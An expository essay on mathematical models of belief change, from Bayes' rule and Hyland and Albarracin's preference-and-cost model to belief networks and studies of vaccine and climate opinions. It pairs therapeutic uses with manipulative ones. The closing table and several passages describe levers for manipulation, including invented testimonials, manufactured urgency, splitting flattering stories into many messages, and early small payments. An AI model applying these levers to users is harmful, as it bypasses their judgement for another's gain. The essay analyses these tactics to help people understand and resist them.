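# Models of belief change in therapy and manipulation, and defences against covert influence

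## What a model of belief change is, and who uses one

A model of belief change is an explicit account of how a person's confidence in a claim changes when they encounter something new, such as an argument, a medical result or a remark from a friend. It describes what the person believes beforehand and what they encounter, and it gives a rule for working out what they believe afterwards. The rule can be an equation, a computer program or a few lines in a therapist's notes. Psychiatrists and psychologists build such models to understand why some beliefs persist despite the evidence and how treatment might weaken them. The same knowledge is useful to anyone who wants to plant a belief in someone else's mind or stop others from doing so.

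### Belief as a degree of confidence

Models of belief change mostly treat belief as a matter of degree, although people usually talk about it as all or nothing. Philosophers call these degrees credences, so someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Clinicians use the word "belief" in a similar way. In *Tracking and changing beliefs during social interaction*, Pott and Schilbach (2022) define beliefs as fairly stable accounts of what a person takes to be true and expects to happen, and add that a person can be more or less sure of them.

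The probability a person gives a claim before some piece of evidence arrives is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule,

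$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, even if the evidence looks striking.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that an old friend has dropped her. The friend then calls to arrange dinner. She judges that such a call is four times as likely if the friend hasn't dropped her as if she has, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. Her prior odds are 3/7, and multiplying them by 1/4 gives posterior odds of 3/28, or about 0.107. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds (0.107/1.107) converts them to a probability of about 9.7%. Her belief shift is the difference between her ratings before and after the call, which is a drop of roughly 20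 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The size of that drop depends on where she started. Had she been 90% sure that the friend had dropped her, the same call would have lowered that only to 69%. A second, equally informative call would take her from 9.7% to about 2.6%, a much smaller shift than the first call produced. This is why Bayesians hold that a fact is evidence only relative to what a particular person already believes, a principle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "confirmational relativity". Predicting someone's posterior therefore requires knowing their prior as well as the evidence.

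In this scheme, a belief that doesn't change can have at least two explanations. The woman may have been practically certain to begin with (a prior of exactly 100% stays at 100% whatever she learns). Or she may interpret the call differently, perhaps as something people do out of guilt after dropping someone, in which case her likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the call gives her almost no evidence either way. The two look alike from outside, but they are different problems for someone trying to help her, because more phone calls would do little to change how she interprets them.

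Bayes' rule prescribes how confidence should change, but people don't necessarily follow it. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, compare real people against this benchmark and point out that it assumes changing one's mind has no drawbacks. A politician who breaks with the party line, or a scientist who retracts a favourite hypothesis, suffers for it. Beliefs can also bring comfort or keep a person in good standing with a group. A usable model of a real person has to allow for these effects.

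### One person or a whole population

A large literature, much of it by physicists, models how opinion changes in groups. It mostly deals with whether a group reaches consensus, breaks into several camps or polarises into two, rather than with how one person's beliefs change. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews models in which each of many individuals has an opinion, often just +1 or −1, and changes it by a simple rule on meeting others. In the voter model, one of the oldest, an individual picks a neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's opinion. The individuals are kept simple on purpose because the object of study is the group, much as a physicist can study a gas without tracking any particular molecule.

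That is a sensible choice for asking whether a country will split over a referendum, but it is little use to a therapist whose patient is convinced that the neighbours are watching him. The therapist needs an agent-level model, which describes how one person's beliefs change and includes that person's prior, their reading of the evidence and whatever they stand to lose by giving the belief up.

Averages from large studies are not enough, because a pattern across people need not hold within any one of them. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports an example from work by Fisher and colleagues. Across people, those who were more fearful also avoided more. When the researchers followed individuals over time, one subgroup showed no link between fear and avoidance, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. Treating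 a group correlation as if it described an individual is the ecological fallacy, which *Restoring the missing person to personalized medicine and precision psychiatry* describes as widespread in neuroscience.

*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* warns that a group's average may not describe most of its members. If an argument raises belief by 20 points in half its audience and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the average effect is zero, although everyone's belief changed.

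A broadcaster can often accept this, because a message that persuades a small share of a large audience may be worth sending. A therapist, however, has to help one particular patient. Targeted persuasion also has to work on a particular person once it becomes a conversation, because what to say next depends on how that person took the last message.

The two levels connect. Hewson and Fang (2024), in *Evaluating internal and external dissonance of belief dynamics in social systems*, describe a "network within a network", in which a person's beliefs constrain one another and are also influenced by the beliefs of the people around them. Someone whose own beliefs on an issue conflict may resolve the conflict by going along with a clear social consensus. An agent-level model may therefore include the person's friends and family, but only as influences on that person's beliefs.

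### Abelson's question

In 1963 the American psychologist Robert Abelson asked whether one could specify a realistic model of attitude change, and of resistance to change, "in sufficient process detail so that a computer could simulate it". Zhang, Lee and Chen (2023) quote the passage in *Leveraging Contextual Counterfactuals Toward Belief Calibration*. In it, Abelson imagines a person whose beliefs are challenged and who must solve the problem "What am I to believe now?"

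Abelson had worked at both levels. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *In Memoriam*, he took part in one of the first simulations of voter behaviour in 1960, and in 1965 he and John Carroll simulated a single true believer. The believer was Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964, though the paper referred only to "a well-known right-winger".

*EP 4.3* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) explains how the program worked. It stored beliefs as pairs of a subject and something said about it, such as "Cuba" and "subverts Latin America", and gave every element a positive or negative value. A user typed in a claim and who had made it. If a favoured source reported that a good actor had done a good thing, the program expressed joy and stored the claim. If the claim was unwelcome, the program searched its memory for grounds to deny it, or else explained it away by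 supposing that someone else was really in control, that the act was an accident, or that it would lead to a more fitting result in the end. The program saved successful excuses for reuse and so developed a style of rationalising over time.

The program is crude, but unlike Bayes' rule, it spells out the steps by which a simulated believer resists a claim because the claim is unpleasant.

Joseph Weizenbaum's program Eliza could imitate a psychotherapist by turning a user's sentences back into questions, with no understanding of the user. In 1966 he proposed that a later version should build up a picture of the user's beliefs during the conversation and use it to detect rationalisations and contradictions. Wardrip-Fruin reports that nobody built that version, and Weizenbaum later came to scorn psychological simulation. In 1974 he published a program that answered any input with a blank and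 offered it as a faithful simulation of an autistic child. The joke is cruel, but he was right that a program can reproduce what people do without explaining why they do it. This should concern anyone who relies on an agent-level model, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail as soon as the conversation turns to something new.

### The people who use them

Therapists used informal models of belief long before anyone wrote equations for them. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for instance, rests on the idea that unhelpful beliefs drive distress and that changing them can relieve it. Pott and Schilbach want to combine this tradition with computational psychiatry, which uses mathematics to describe how patients form and revise beliefs. Clinicians define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in response to conflicting evidence. Pott and Schilbach favour a Bayesian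 account, in which the fault is in how the patient updates beliefs, and a model might help to locate that fault.

The public-health communicator usually deals with more people and has less time for each, but *Innovative methods for observing and changing complex health behaviors* argues for building a separate statistical model for each person, from many observations, to tailor programmes to them. Most of this work is persuasion, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define broadly as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. A nurse who shows a hesitant parent the risks of a vaccine next to the risks of the disease is persuading with reasons the parent can examine. Definitions of manipulation differ, but as a starting point, it works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in the target's judgement.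 *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly contrasts reasons a person can consciously weigh with influence that bypasses such weighing.

Fraudsters use social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access, money or information. The standard example in NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, is stealing a password. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fuller example, a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and later contacts pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. The advertisements were aimed fairly broadly, but the scammers then worked on each man individually and kept daily reports estimating how much they could eventually take from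 him.

A covert influence campaign is an organised effort to change beliefs or behaviour that conceals who is behind it. Such campaigns often have political aims and large audiences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed operators in Russia who were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website carried an index of national sovereignty that made Russia look good, and 34 of the 36 articles that investigators sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Its operators had put most of their effort into making the institute look trustworthy. In Bayesian terms, they were trying to raise the likelihood ratio that readers attach to whatever it publishes next.

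OpenAI acted as a defender in both cases, banning the accounts and publishing its findings. Other defenders include platforms, security teams and teachers. They also need some model of belief change, at least to work out which people a given deception would fool and what warning would reach them in time.

### What the prediction leaves open

Suppose one of the men on that dating site thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a swindle. The site shows him a feed of messages congratulating other clients on their bonuses and prizes. He judges such a feed to be four times as likely on an honest site as on a crooked one. His odds that the site is a swindle therefore fall from 3/7 to 3/28, a probability of about 9.7%.

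This calculation uses the same numbers as the one for the woman and her friend, and the arithmetic is correct. But the scammers had invented the clients. A crooked site is at least as likely as an honest one to show such a feed, so the man's suspicion should not have dropped at all. An agent-level model predicts his change of mind from the likelihood ratio he actually uses, so its prediction will be correct whether or not someone has faked the evidence.

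Requiring true evidence would rule out the dating site, but it would not settle whether a change of mind is good for the person. Hyland and Albarracin note that a belief's usefulness can be independent of its truth. A gravely ill patient may be more hopeful than the statistics warrant, and a doctor with a good model of that patient could probably correct this in an afternoon. Whether the doctor should depends on the patient's interests and wishes. Hyland and Albarracin conclude from their own model that information should be presented in manageable steps that lead people "towards desired beliefs", but they do not specify who desires those beliefs. In a clinic it is presumably the patient, but a fraudster could use the same method to lead people towards beliefs that the fraudster wants them to hold.

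Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish two harms of manipulation. Any attempt at manipulation does process harm, because it tries to subvert the target's ability to reason and decide. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the target's interests. Someone who scares a smoker into quitting with an invented scan result may well have improved the smoker's health, but has still bypassed the smoker's judgement. A more accurate model of belief change would not settle whether a use of it is acceptable, since better predictions help a fraudster as much as a therapist. That depends on what the influencer has disclosed and what the person would want if they knew what was being done.

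## Modelling a single belief: evidence, preference and the cost of changing one's mind

In September 2025, Hyland and Albarracin published a model that extends Bayes' rule to include what a person would like to be true and the trouble of giving up an old belief. In this model, changing one's mind is a kind of decision in which a person settles on the level of confidence that best balances how good the belief is to hold, how well it explains what they have just seen, and how far it is from what they believed before.

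### The terms of the model

The model gives every possible new belief a score, and the person adopts the belief with the highest one. Write $p$ for the prior, $q$ for a candidate new belief, $s$ for the state of the world (the friend has dropped her, or hasn't) and $o$ for the observation (the friend's phone call). The score is

$$F(q) = U(q) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(o \mid s)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

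$U(q)$ is belief utility, meaning what the person gains or loses by holding the belief, apart from whether it is true. (Hyland and Albarracin call this part "affective utility" and use "belief utility" for the first two terms together.)

The middle term measures how well the new belief fits the evidence. It is the average log probability of the observation across the states, with each state weighted by its probability under the new belief. It is high when the new belief puts most of its probability on states that would have made the observation likely. The evidence weight, α, is how much the person cares about this fit.

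The last term is the penalty for changing a belief. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each state contributes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and the divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows faster than the size of the change. A drop from 30% to 9.7% has a divergence of 0.121. A drop from 30% to 22.6% is more than a third as large, but its divergence is 0.014, roughly a ninth as much. The divergence is multiplied by the updating cost, λ. If λ is enormous, the person never changes their mind, and if it is zero, they can believe whatever they like without penalty.

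The general idea predates this model. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, used a formula borrowed from physics to describe decision-makers who trade expected utility against the cost of processing information. Economists had also already modelled people as taking pleasure in their beliefs. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, used the same divergence as a penalty, but measured it from what an objective observer would believe. A high penalty therefore keeps people close to the truth in their model, but close to their previous beliefs in Hyland and Albarracin's.

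### The solution for a yes-or-no belief

Hyland and Albarracin explore their model by computer simulation. For a belief with only two states, the model also has an exact solution, derived here from their formula.

Suppose that utility is linear, so that each extra point of confidence is worth the same to the person. Let Δ be the utility of fully believing the claim minus the utility of fully disbelieving it. Let $L_1$ and $L_0$ be the probabilities of the observation if the claim is true and if it is false. From here on, $p$ and $q$ are simply the old and new probabilities of the claim. Apart from a constant, the score is

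$$F(q) = \Delta q + \alpha\left[q\log L_1 + (1-q)\log L_0\right] - \lambda\left[q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

At the highest score the slope is zero:

$$\Delta + \alpha\log\frac{L_1}{L_0} - \lambda\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right] = 0$$

The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and rearranging gives

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\times\text{log likelihood ratio} + \frac{\Delta}{\lambda}$$

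When λ is above zero, the score curves downward everywhere, so it has only one such maximum. With no preference (Δ = 0) and α equal to λ, the equation is Bayes' rule, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds.

In the earlier example, the woman whose friend calls has a prior of 30%, and the call has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If believing the friendship is over also spares her the risk of being let down again, we can represent that preference as Δ = 1. Her old log-odds are −0.847 and the log likelihood ratio is −1.386, so with α and λ both at 1 her new log-odds are −0.847 − 1.386 + 1 = −1.234, a probability of about 23%. Under Bayes' rule, the same call would lower her probability to 9.7%. If changing her mind is harder and λ is 4, the call lowers her log-odds by only 0.347 and the preference raises them by only 0.25, leaving her at about 28%, close to her original 30%.

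The updating cost, λ, divides the evidence and the preference alike, so it affects how far she moves but not in which direction. The direction depends on whether the evidence, weighted by α, outweighs the preference. Suppose the friendly phone call had been weaker evidence, with a ratio of 1/2. The logarithm of that ratio is −0.693, which is smaller in size than her preference of 1, so with α and λ at 1 her suspicion would rise to 37% after the call. Halving λ alone, which makes it easier for her to change her mind, would raise her suspicion further, to 44%.

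Evidence gets its proper weight only when α equals λ, so a high evidence weight can also lead to poor judgement. With α = 4 and λ = 1, the original call would take her belief below half a percent, because she would treat one call as four separate calls.

### A preference works like extra evidence

With λ at 1, a preference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as would evidence that is 2.7 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) presents a model of wishful thinking in which what a person stands to gain affects their beliefs as though it were evidence. One number gives the strength of the effect, and it is negative for pessimists, who lean towards believing what they want to be false.

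A person's beliefs can therefore change when their interests change, even without new information. Mayraz cites Knox and Inkster's 1968 study, in which people betting on horses became more confident in their horse once they had placed the bet. If the same holds elsewhere, a fraudster has a reason to get a small payment from someone early, because a person with money in a scheme has begun to want it to be real.

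One experiment gives some support for a preference term, though the effect was small on average. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) tested 193 students at Purdue University. A computer secretly chose urn X or urn Y and drew a ball from it, and the students estimated the chance that the urn was X. They knew two possible descriptions of the urns' contents, each equally likely beforehand. In half the rounds the students earned the same whichever urn was chosen, and in the other half they earned more if it was X. The extra money raised their estimates for X by 1.7 percentage points. Near the middle of the scale, that corresponds to a Δ/λ of about 0.07, whereas the value of 1 in the worked example would move a 50% belief to 73%. People may have a preference that strong about whether a friend has dropped them, but Qiao's experiment provides no evidence of it.

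The size of the rise also differed greatly between students. Qiao classified about two-thirds of them as weighing both accounts and about a sixth as relying on whichever account fitted the ball better. The first group's estimates rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance, while the second group's rose by 8.4 points. After a purple ball in one of the problems, one account implied a 29% chance of X and the other a 74% chance. A student who averages the two can move slightly towards the preferred answer, while one who relies on a single account can move much further by switching to the other. A preference may therefore affect beliefs largely by changing which account a person accepts. This cannot happen in Hyland and Albarracin's model, because its likelihoods are fixed.

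Studies disagree about whether people give more weight to welcome evidence than to equally informative unwelcome evidence. Hyland and Albarracin state that people do, but Qiao's review of the research includes experiments that found no difference and others in which people responded more strongly to bad news.

### The three simulations

In Hyland and Albarracin's first simulation, a simulated person began with a 30% belief and received evidence that ranged from strongly against the belief they preferred to strongly in favour of it. The researchers ran the simulation for values of λ and α from 1 to 10. A higher λ left the person closer to the prior, and a higher α made them follow the evidence more and their preference less. Hyland and Albarracin add that a low λ makes people more sensitive to what they want to believe. By the equation above, it also makes them more sensitive to the evidence,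 in the same proportion.

The second simulation let the person choose between two items to look at. One supported their preferred belief but would have moved them a long way from their prior, while the other contradicted that belief but would have moved them only a little. The person chose the supporting item when the updating cost was low, which Hyland and Albarracin regard as a form of confirmation bias. Above a certain cost, the person switched to the contradictory item. When the supporting item was also closer to the prior, the person never switched.

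The person with a high updating cost picks the contradictory item because it will hardly change their belief, much as someone might agree to hear the other side's weakest argument. The choice is therefore not a sign of open-mindedness. The simulation also compares the beliefs that each item would produce, so it assumes that the person can foresee how reading an item would affect them. People can often guess this from a headline or the name of a newspaper, but not always.

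In the third simulation, Hyland and Albarracin gave two people the same prior and the same evidence but opposite preferences. When λ and α were low, their final beliefs were far apart, a simple form of polarisation. Raising either parameter brought those beliefs closer together, though not necessarily closer to the Bayesian answer.

In the closed form, the two parameters do this in different ways. If two people start from the same belief but have preferences of Δ and −Δ, their log-odds end up 2Δ/λ apart, whatever the value of α. Suppose both start at 30%, have preferences of 1 and −1, and see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour. With α and λ at 1, they finish at 82% and 39%. Raising λ to 10 brings them to 35% and 31%, because neither has moved much. Raising α to 5 instead brings both above 99%. They seem to agree only because the evidence has pushed both to the top of the scale,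 where a large gap in log-odds is a small gap in percentage points. Their preferences still distort the odds as much as when α was 1, and they would disagree again on a question with weaker evidence.

### Changing a belief in small steps

Hyland and Albarracin's formula doesn't support their advice to present information in small steps, at least for beliefs that people are reluctant to adopt.

Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance and would rather it were false, with a preference of 0.5 against it. The evidence in its favour has a total likelihood ratio of 9, and α and λ are both 1. If all of the evidence arrives at once, the new log-odds are −0.847 + 2.197 − 0.5 = 0.850, or about 70%. (Bayes' rule would give 79%.)

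If we divide the evidence into three equal parts, each with a ratio of about 2.08, and use each posterior as the next prior, the evidence still adds 2.197 in total. But the preference subtracts 0.5 at each of the three updates. The person's belief rises from 30% to 35%, then 41%, and ends at about 46%. With five equal parts, it would end at 24%, lower than it began, even though every part was evidence in favour.

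The effect reverses if the person wants the claim to be true. With a preference of 0.5 in its favour, one step gives 86% and three steps give 95%. If the model is right, a swindler can make a flattering story more convincing by spreading it over many messages, but a doctor who breaks an unwelcome diagnosis in small steps makes it less convincing.

Hyland and Albarracin's advice rests on a separate argument from thermodynamics. They cite a result that when a physical system moves from one state to another in K stages, the energy wasted, measured as the entropy produced, is at least $L^2/2K$, where L is a measure of the distance between the two states. Salamon, Andresen and colleagues (2023) explain why in *More Stages Decrease Dissipation in Irreversible Step Processes*. The waste in a short step grows with the square of its length, so K steps of length L/K waste $K \times \tfrac{1}{2}(L/K)^2$,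 which is $L^2/2K$. Their examples include distillation columns, which become more efficient with every added tray, and liquid helium containers, which are wrapped in hundreds of layers of thin film.

The divergence in the belief model behaves similarly. Going from 30% to 70% in one step gives a divergence of 0.34, while three steps of equal size in log-odds give a total of 0.11. But the thermodynamic result compares routes between a fixed start and a fixed end, whereas a person in the belief model need not arrive at 70%. After each piece of evidence they stop at whatever belief scores best, and a reluctant person stops short every time. Salamon and colleagues also point out that a process with more steps runs more slowly, which matters in therapy because a patient may not come back for later sessions.

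The advice could still be right if people's resistance depends on the size of the step. If a third of the evidence aroused only a third of the preference, three steps would reach the same 70% as one. Small steps would do better only if resistance shrank faster than the evidence. Suppose a shock makes people more resistant, so that λ is 4 for all the evidence at once and only 1 for each third. A single step then takes the person to 40%, and three steps take them to 46%. Some people may well be like that, but it is an extra assumption, because the formula treats λ as a constant.

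The result depends on whether people apply their wishes to each new fact or only to the evidence as a whole. Caplin and Leahy consider both. In their cumulative version, the penalty depends on how far the person's final belief is from what all the evidence so far would justify. The preference then counts once however the evidence arrives, so one step and three steps both give 70%. In their flow version, the penalty applies to how the person interprets each new piece of information. Hyland and Albarracin leave this question open because their model has no account of time. Using it repeatedly, as above, assumes that people apply their wishes to each new fact.

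A better reason to think that small steps might work comes from *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021). The researchers showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks and asked which deck it had come from. The decks differed slightly in some rounds and greatly in others. People made too much of evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and too little of evidence above it. They treated the very weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. In the belief model, this means that α/λ falls as the evidence gets stronger, rather than staying constant. The researchers found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock option prices, so it probably isn't limited to card games.

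Their fitted curve lets us redo the test. People would treat a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 9 as if the ratio were about 5, and three pieces with ratios of 2.08 each as if their combined ratio were about 8. With no preference either way, one step would raise a 30% belief to 68%, and three steps would raise it to 78%. Three small steps remain more effective as long as the preference against the claim is below about 0.24. At 0.5 they are again less effective, raising the belief to 44%, compared with 56% for one step. On these numbers, presenting evidence gradually works better than presenting it all at once for someone who is slow to take it in but doesn't much mind the conclusion, and worse for someone who does mind.

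Even this is an extrapolation, because Augenblick and colleagues did not give people one signal after another about the same question. When they showed three cards together, people gave them less weight than a single, equally informative card, but everyone did the three-card rounds later and may have grown more cautious by then.

### The reaction people expect from others

Fear of how other people will react to a change of mind helps keep a belief in place. Hyland and Albarracin cite a finding that people exaggerate this danger, from *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025). In ten studies with 4,535 participants in the United States, the researchers asked supporters of the two main parties how fellow supporters would treat them for moving towards the other party's view on an issue such as abortion or gun control, then compared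 the answers with how fellow supporters actually reacted. Expected rejection exceeded actual rejection by about 0.87 standard deviations (the effect size, d), which psychologists consider a large gap.

*People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) includes a study in which 278 people chatted live by text in pairs. The researchers then told one member of each pair that the other had drifted slightly from the party's position. Those who had supposedly drifted put the chance that their partner would ask to work with someone new at 18.7%, but only 7.9% of partners did so.

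In the model, such a penalty belongs in the preference term because it makes one particular belief more comfortable than another, whereas the updating cost applies to movement in any direction. Correcting an exaggerated fear would reduce Δ, so the same evidence would move the person further. Spelman and colleagues tried something close to this with people who had actually changed their minds in the previous year. Those who first listed three things they had done for their party expected less rejection than those who listed three things they had done against it. The exercise narrowed the gap between expected and actual rejection but did not close it. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the comparison group feeling worse after being reminded of its disloyalty.

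These studies are weaker evidence about belief than Hyland and Albarracin's use of them suggests. They mainly concern whether people will admit to a change of mind, and many of the participants had already changed theirs. Someone who dreads other people's reactions may plausibly also avoid being persuaded, but that is a separate claim. Most of the participants were also dealing with strangers, whereas a man who stands to lose his brother's friendship over an election may have judged the risk correctly. Spelman told Dolan that the consequences of dissent are real.

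### What the model can be used for

Hyland and Albarracin present only simulations, each covering a single update with parameters they chose. They have not fitted the model to human data, so there is no basis yet for assigning a value of λ to a particular patient. They list modelling change over time and empirical testing as future work.

Fitting the model would take some care because only the ratios α/λ and Δ/λ affect the result, so no set of before-and-after ratings can determine all three parameters. A single pair of ratings can't even determine the two ratios. The woman who ends at 23% might have a preference of 1 and give the call its full weight, or she might have no preference and give the call only 28% of its proper weight. Evidence pointing the other way would distinguish the two cases. Hearing something four times as likely if her friend *had* dropped her would move her from 30%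 to 82% in the first case, but only to 39% in the second. She needs help with whatever makes the belief attractive in the first case, and mostly needs more evidence in the second. A model of one belief leaves out how much that belief's links to her other beliefs keep it from changing.

Even without fitted numbers, the model separates the factors a person could target to change someone's belief. Each can be targeted honestly or dishonestly.

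| Lever | Place in the model | Helpful use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The likelihood ratio | A nurse shows a parent the risks of a vaccine next to those of the disease | A fraudulent site displays messages from invented satisfied clients |
| Evidence weight | α | A therapist asks a patient to decide in advance what would count against the belief | A caller invents an emergency so that the target has no time to check the story |
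| Preference | Δ | A friend reassures someone that the group will react more mildly than they fear | A recruiter makes affection or belonging depend on holding the belief |
| Updating cost | λ | A teacher lets a student correct a mistake without embarrassment | A group humiliates members who admit to having been wrong |
| Choice of what to look at | Which observations reach the person | A therapist and patient agree on a test that could come out either way | A swindler persuades the target not to discuss the matter with family |

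## Modelling connected beliefs and checking the model against people

A parent who doubts that childhood vaccines are safe often has other doubts, perhaps about whether vaccines work or whether doctors are honest about them. A belief network includes these related beliefs and links showing which of them support or undermine one another. The review *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) attributes some changes of belief to social influence and others to "internal consistency", meaning that people prefer changes that make their beliefs fit together better.

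### Three beliefs that support one another

Take three beliefs: that vaccines are safe, that they work, and that doctors give honest advice about them. Score each belief +1 if the parent accepts it and −1 if the parent rejects it. Each belief supports the other two, so there are three links, and we can give them all a strength of 1. The product of two scores is +1 if the beliefs agree and −1 if they don't. The network's energy, a term from physics, is minus the sum of these products:

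$$H = -(b_1b_2 + b_1b_3 + b_2b_3)$$

High energy means inconsistent beliefs. A parent who rejects all three beliefs has an energy of −3, the lowest possible. If a nurse convinces this parent that vaccines are safe but the other two beliefs don't change, two of the three links join beliefs that disagree, and the energy rises to +1. If the parent then accepts the other two beliefs, the energy returns to −3. The sceptic and the supporter are equally consistent, but anyone who moves from one position to the other one belief at a time has to pass through an inconsistent stage.

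Dalege and van der Does (2021), in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs*, give a formula for the probability that a belief flips:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,\Delta H}}$$

ΔH is the change in energy that the flip would cause, and β is how strongly consistency governs the outcome. Its inverse, 1/β, is the temperature. At a very high temperature beliefs flip almost at random, whatever their neighbours. (Dalege and van der Does count each link twice in a network's total energy, but in their formula too, the first flip costs 4.)

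With β at 1, a parent who rejects all three beliefs has a 1.8% chance of flipping whichever one they reconsider. If evidence adds to the log-odds as in Bayes' rule, the nurse would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 55 to bring the parent to even odds of accepting that vaccines are safe. Once the parent accepts this, the belief has a 98% chance of flipping back when they next reconsider it. Each of the other two beliefs has a 50% chance of flipping, because one of its neighbours is now accepted and the other is rejected.

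If the parent reconsiders one belief at a time, chosen at random, the lone change is undone in about two cases out of three before the network is consistent again. In the remaining third, the other two beliefs change to match it. If the nurse changes two beliefs at once, the third changes to match them in about two cases out of three. If something keeps the first belief in place, such as regular visits to the same nurse, the other two agree with it about 95% of the time in the long run.

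### A survey on vaccines and modified food

Dalege and van der Does tested their model with 979 people in the United States who had at least slight doubts about the safety of childhood vaccines or genetically modified food. Participants answered questions about their moral beliefs, such as whether vaccines benefit children, and about what they thought doctors, scientists, relatives and others believed. They completed this survey four times over about a month. Between the second and third surveys, most of them read a message about safety that quoted the US National Academies of Sciences.

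The researchers measured each link by a partial correlation, which is how strongly two beliefs go together across people after accounting for the other beliefs. They used these links to calculate each person's energy, which they interpret as dissonance, the inconsistency that can make people uncomfortable with what they believe. They estimated temperature for the whole group from how loosely its beliefs were connected. The method assumes that links estimated from a group also hold for its members, and Dalege and van der Does offer some evidence that they do.

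People with higher energy before the message changed their moral beliefs more after it. The correlation was 0.12 for genetically modified food and 0.16 for vaccines, so energy accounted for about 1% to 3% of the variation in the amount of change. Their beliefs were also somewhat more consistent afterwards. However, the model didn't predict which direction people would move in, and 46% of participants moved towards acceptance while 42% moved towards scepticism.

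In the toy network, a parent with an energy of +1 can become consistent by accepting everything or by rejecting everything. Both end at −3, so energy alone doesn't predict which way the parent will move. That would take another term favouring one side, which Dalege and van der Does left out of their energy equation. A health agency could use their model to find people who are slightly more likely than average to change their minds, but not to tell which of them its message would make more sceptical.

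Careless answers could also produce part of the result. Someone who misreads a question will look inconsistent, and will probably appear to change when they answer it correctly the next time. The analysis of belief change left out the control group, which saw no message, so it can't show how much of the change would have happened without the message. The estimated temperature fell most between the first two questionnaires, before anyone had read the message. Dalege and van der Does attribute this to people paying more attention to their beliefs. If they are right, asking people what they believe changes how those beliefs fit together.

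Later work has been more successful at predicting the direction of belief change. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024) uses a language model to place similar beliefs close together on a map. Given two opposing beliefs, people tended to choose the one closer to what they had believed before, and did so more reliably when the other was much further away. The map is therefore more useful for predicting the choices of people with a clear leaning than those of people torn between the two, whom a persuader or therapist might most want to understand.

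### A map of beliefs on Twitter

Surveys like this one record beliefs only a few times. In *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter*, Introne (2023) tried to follow them more closely using 4.7 million English-language tweets about climate change from May to October 2020. A program picked out simple statements from the tweets and grouped those with similar meanings. Introne then placed users on a two-dimensional map according to the mix of statements in their recent tweets. Crowded places on this map, called attractors, represent combinations of beliefs that many users expressed. The strongest attractor combined mainstream American climate activism with support for Joe Biden. Another was the view that the climate may be changing but there is no crisis.

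Users were more likely to switch attractors if they were far from the centre of their current one, or if few other users were in it. Between 28% and 44% of switches were to one of the five nearest of the other 19 attractors, depending on how much past tweeting the map took into account. Choosing at random would have given about 26%, so the lower figure is hardly evidence that people move in small steps.

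It is also unclear how much the map reveals about belief. One language model that Introne tried gave "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a similarity of 0.9 out of 1, so Introne retrained a model using information about which users were sceptics. This makes it less surprising that sceptics and believers ended up in different areas of the map. Introne also acknowledges that the tweets may follow the news more than they reflect people's beliefs.

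Even so, Introne warns that the technology "could be used to manipulate belief intentionally" and says regulation is urgently needed. A better version might predict whether a particular person is about to become a climate sceptic, fall for misinformation or join an extremist network.

### Whether changing one belief changes the others

The survey and the Twitter map show which beliefs occur together, but not whether changing one would change another. Coppock and Green (2022) tested this in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, using survey experiments with members of the public and political elites. A change in one attitude did not necessarily affect related ones, even among people whose views normally went together. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects nine misstatements in the article, including a pooled ratio with the wrong sign, but the conclusion stands. The average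 effect on the other attitudes was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

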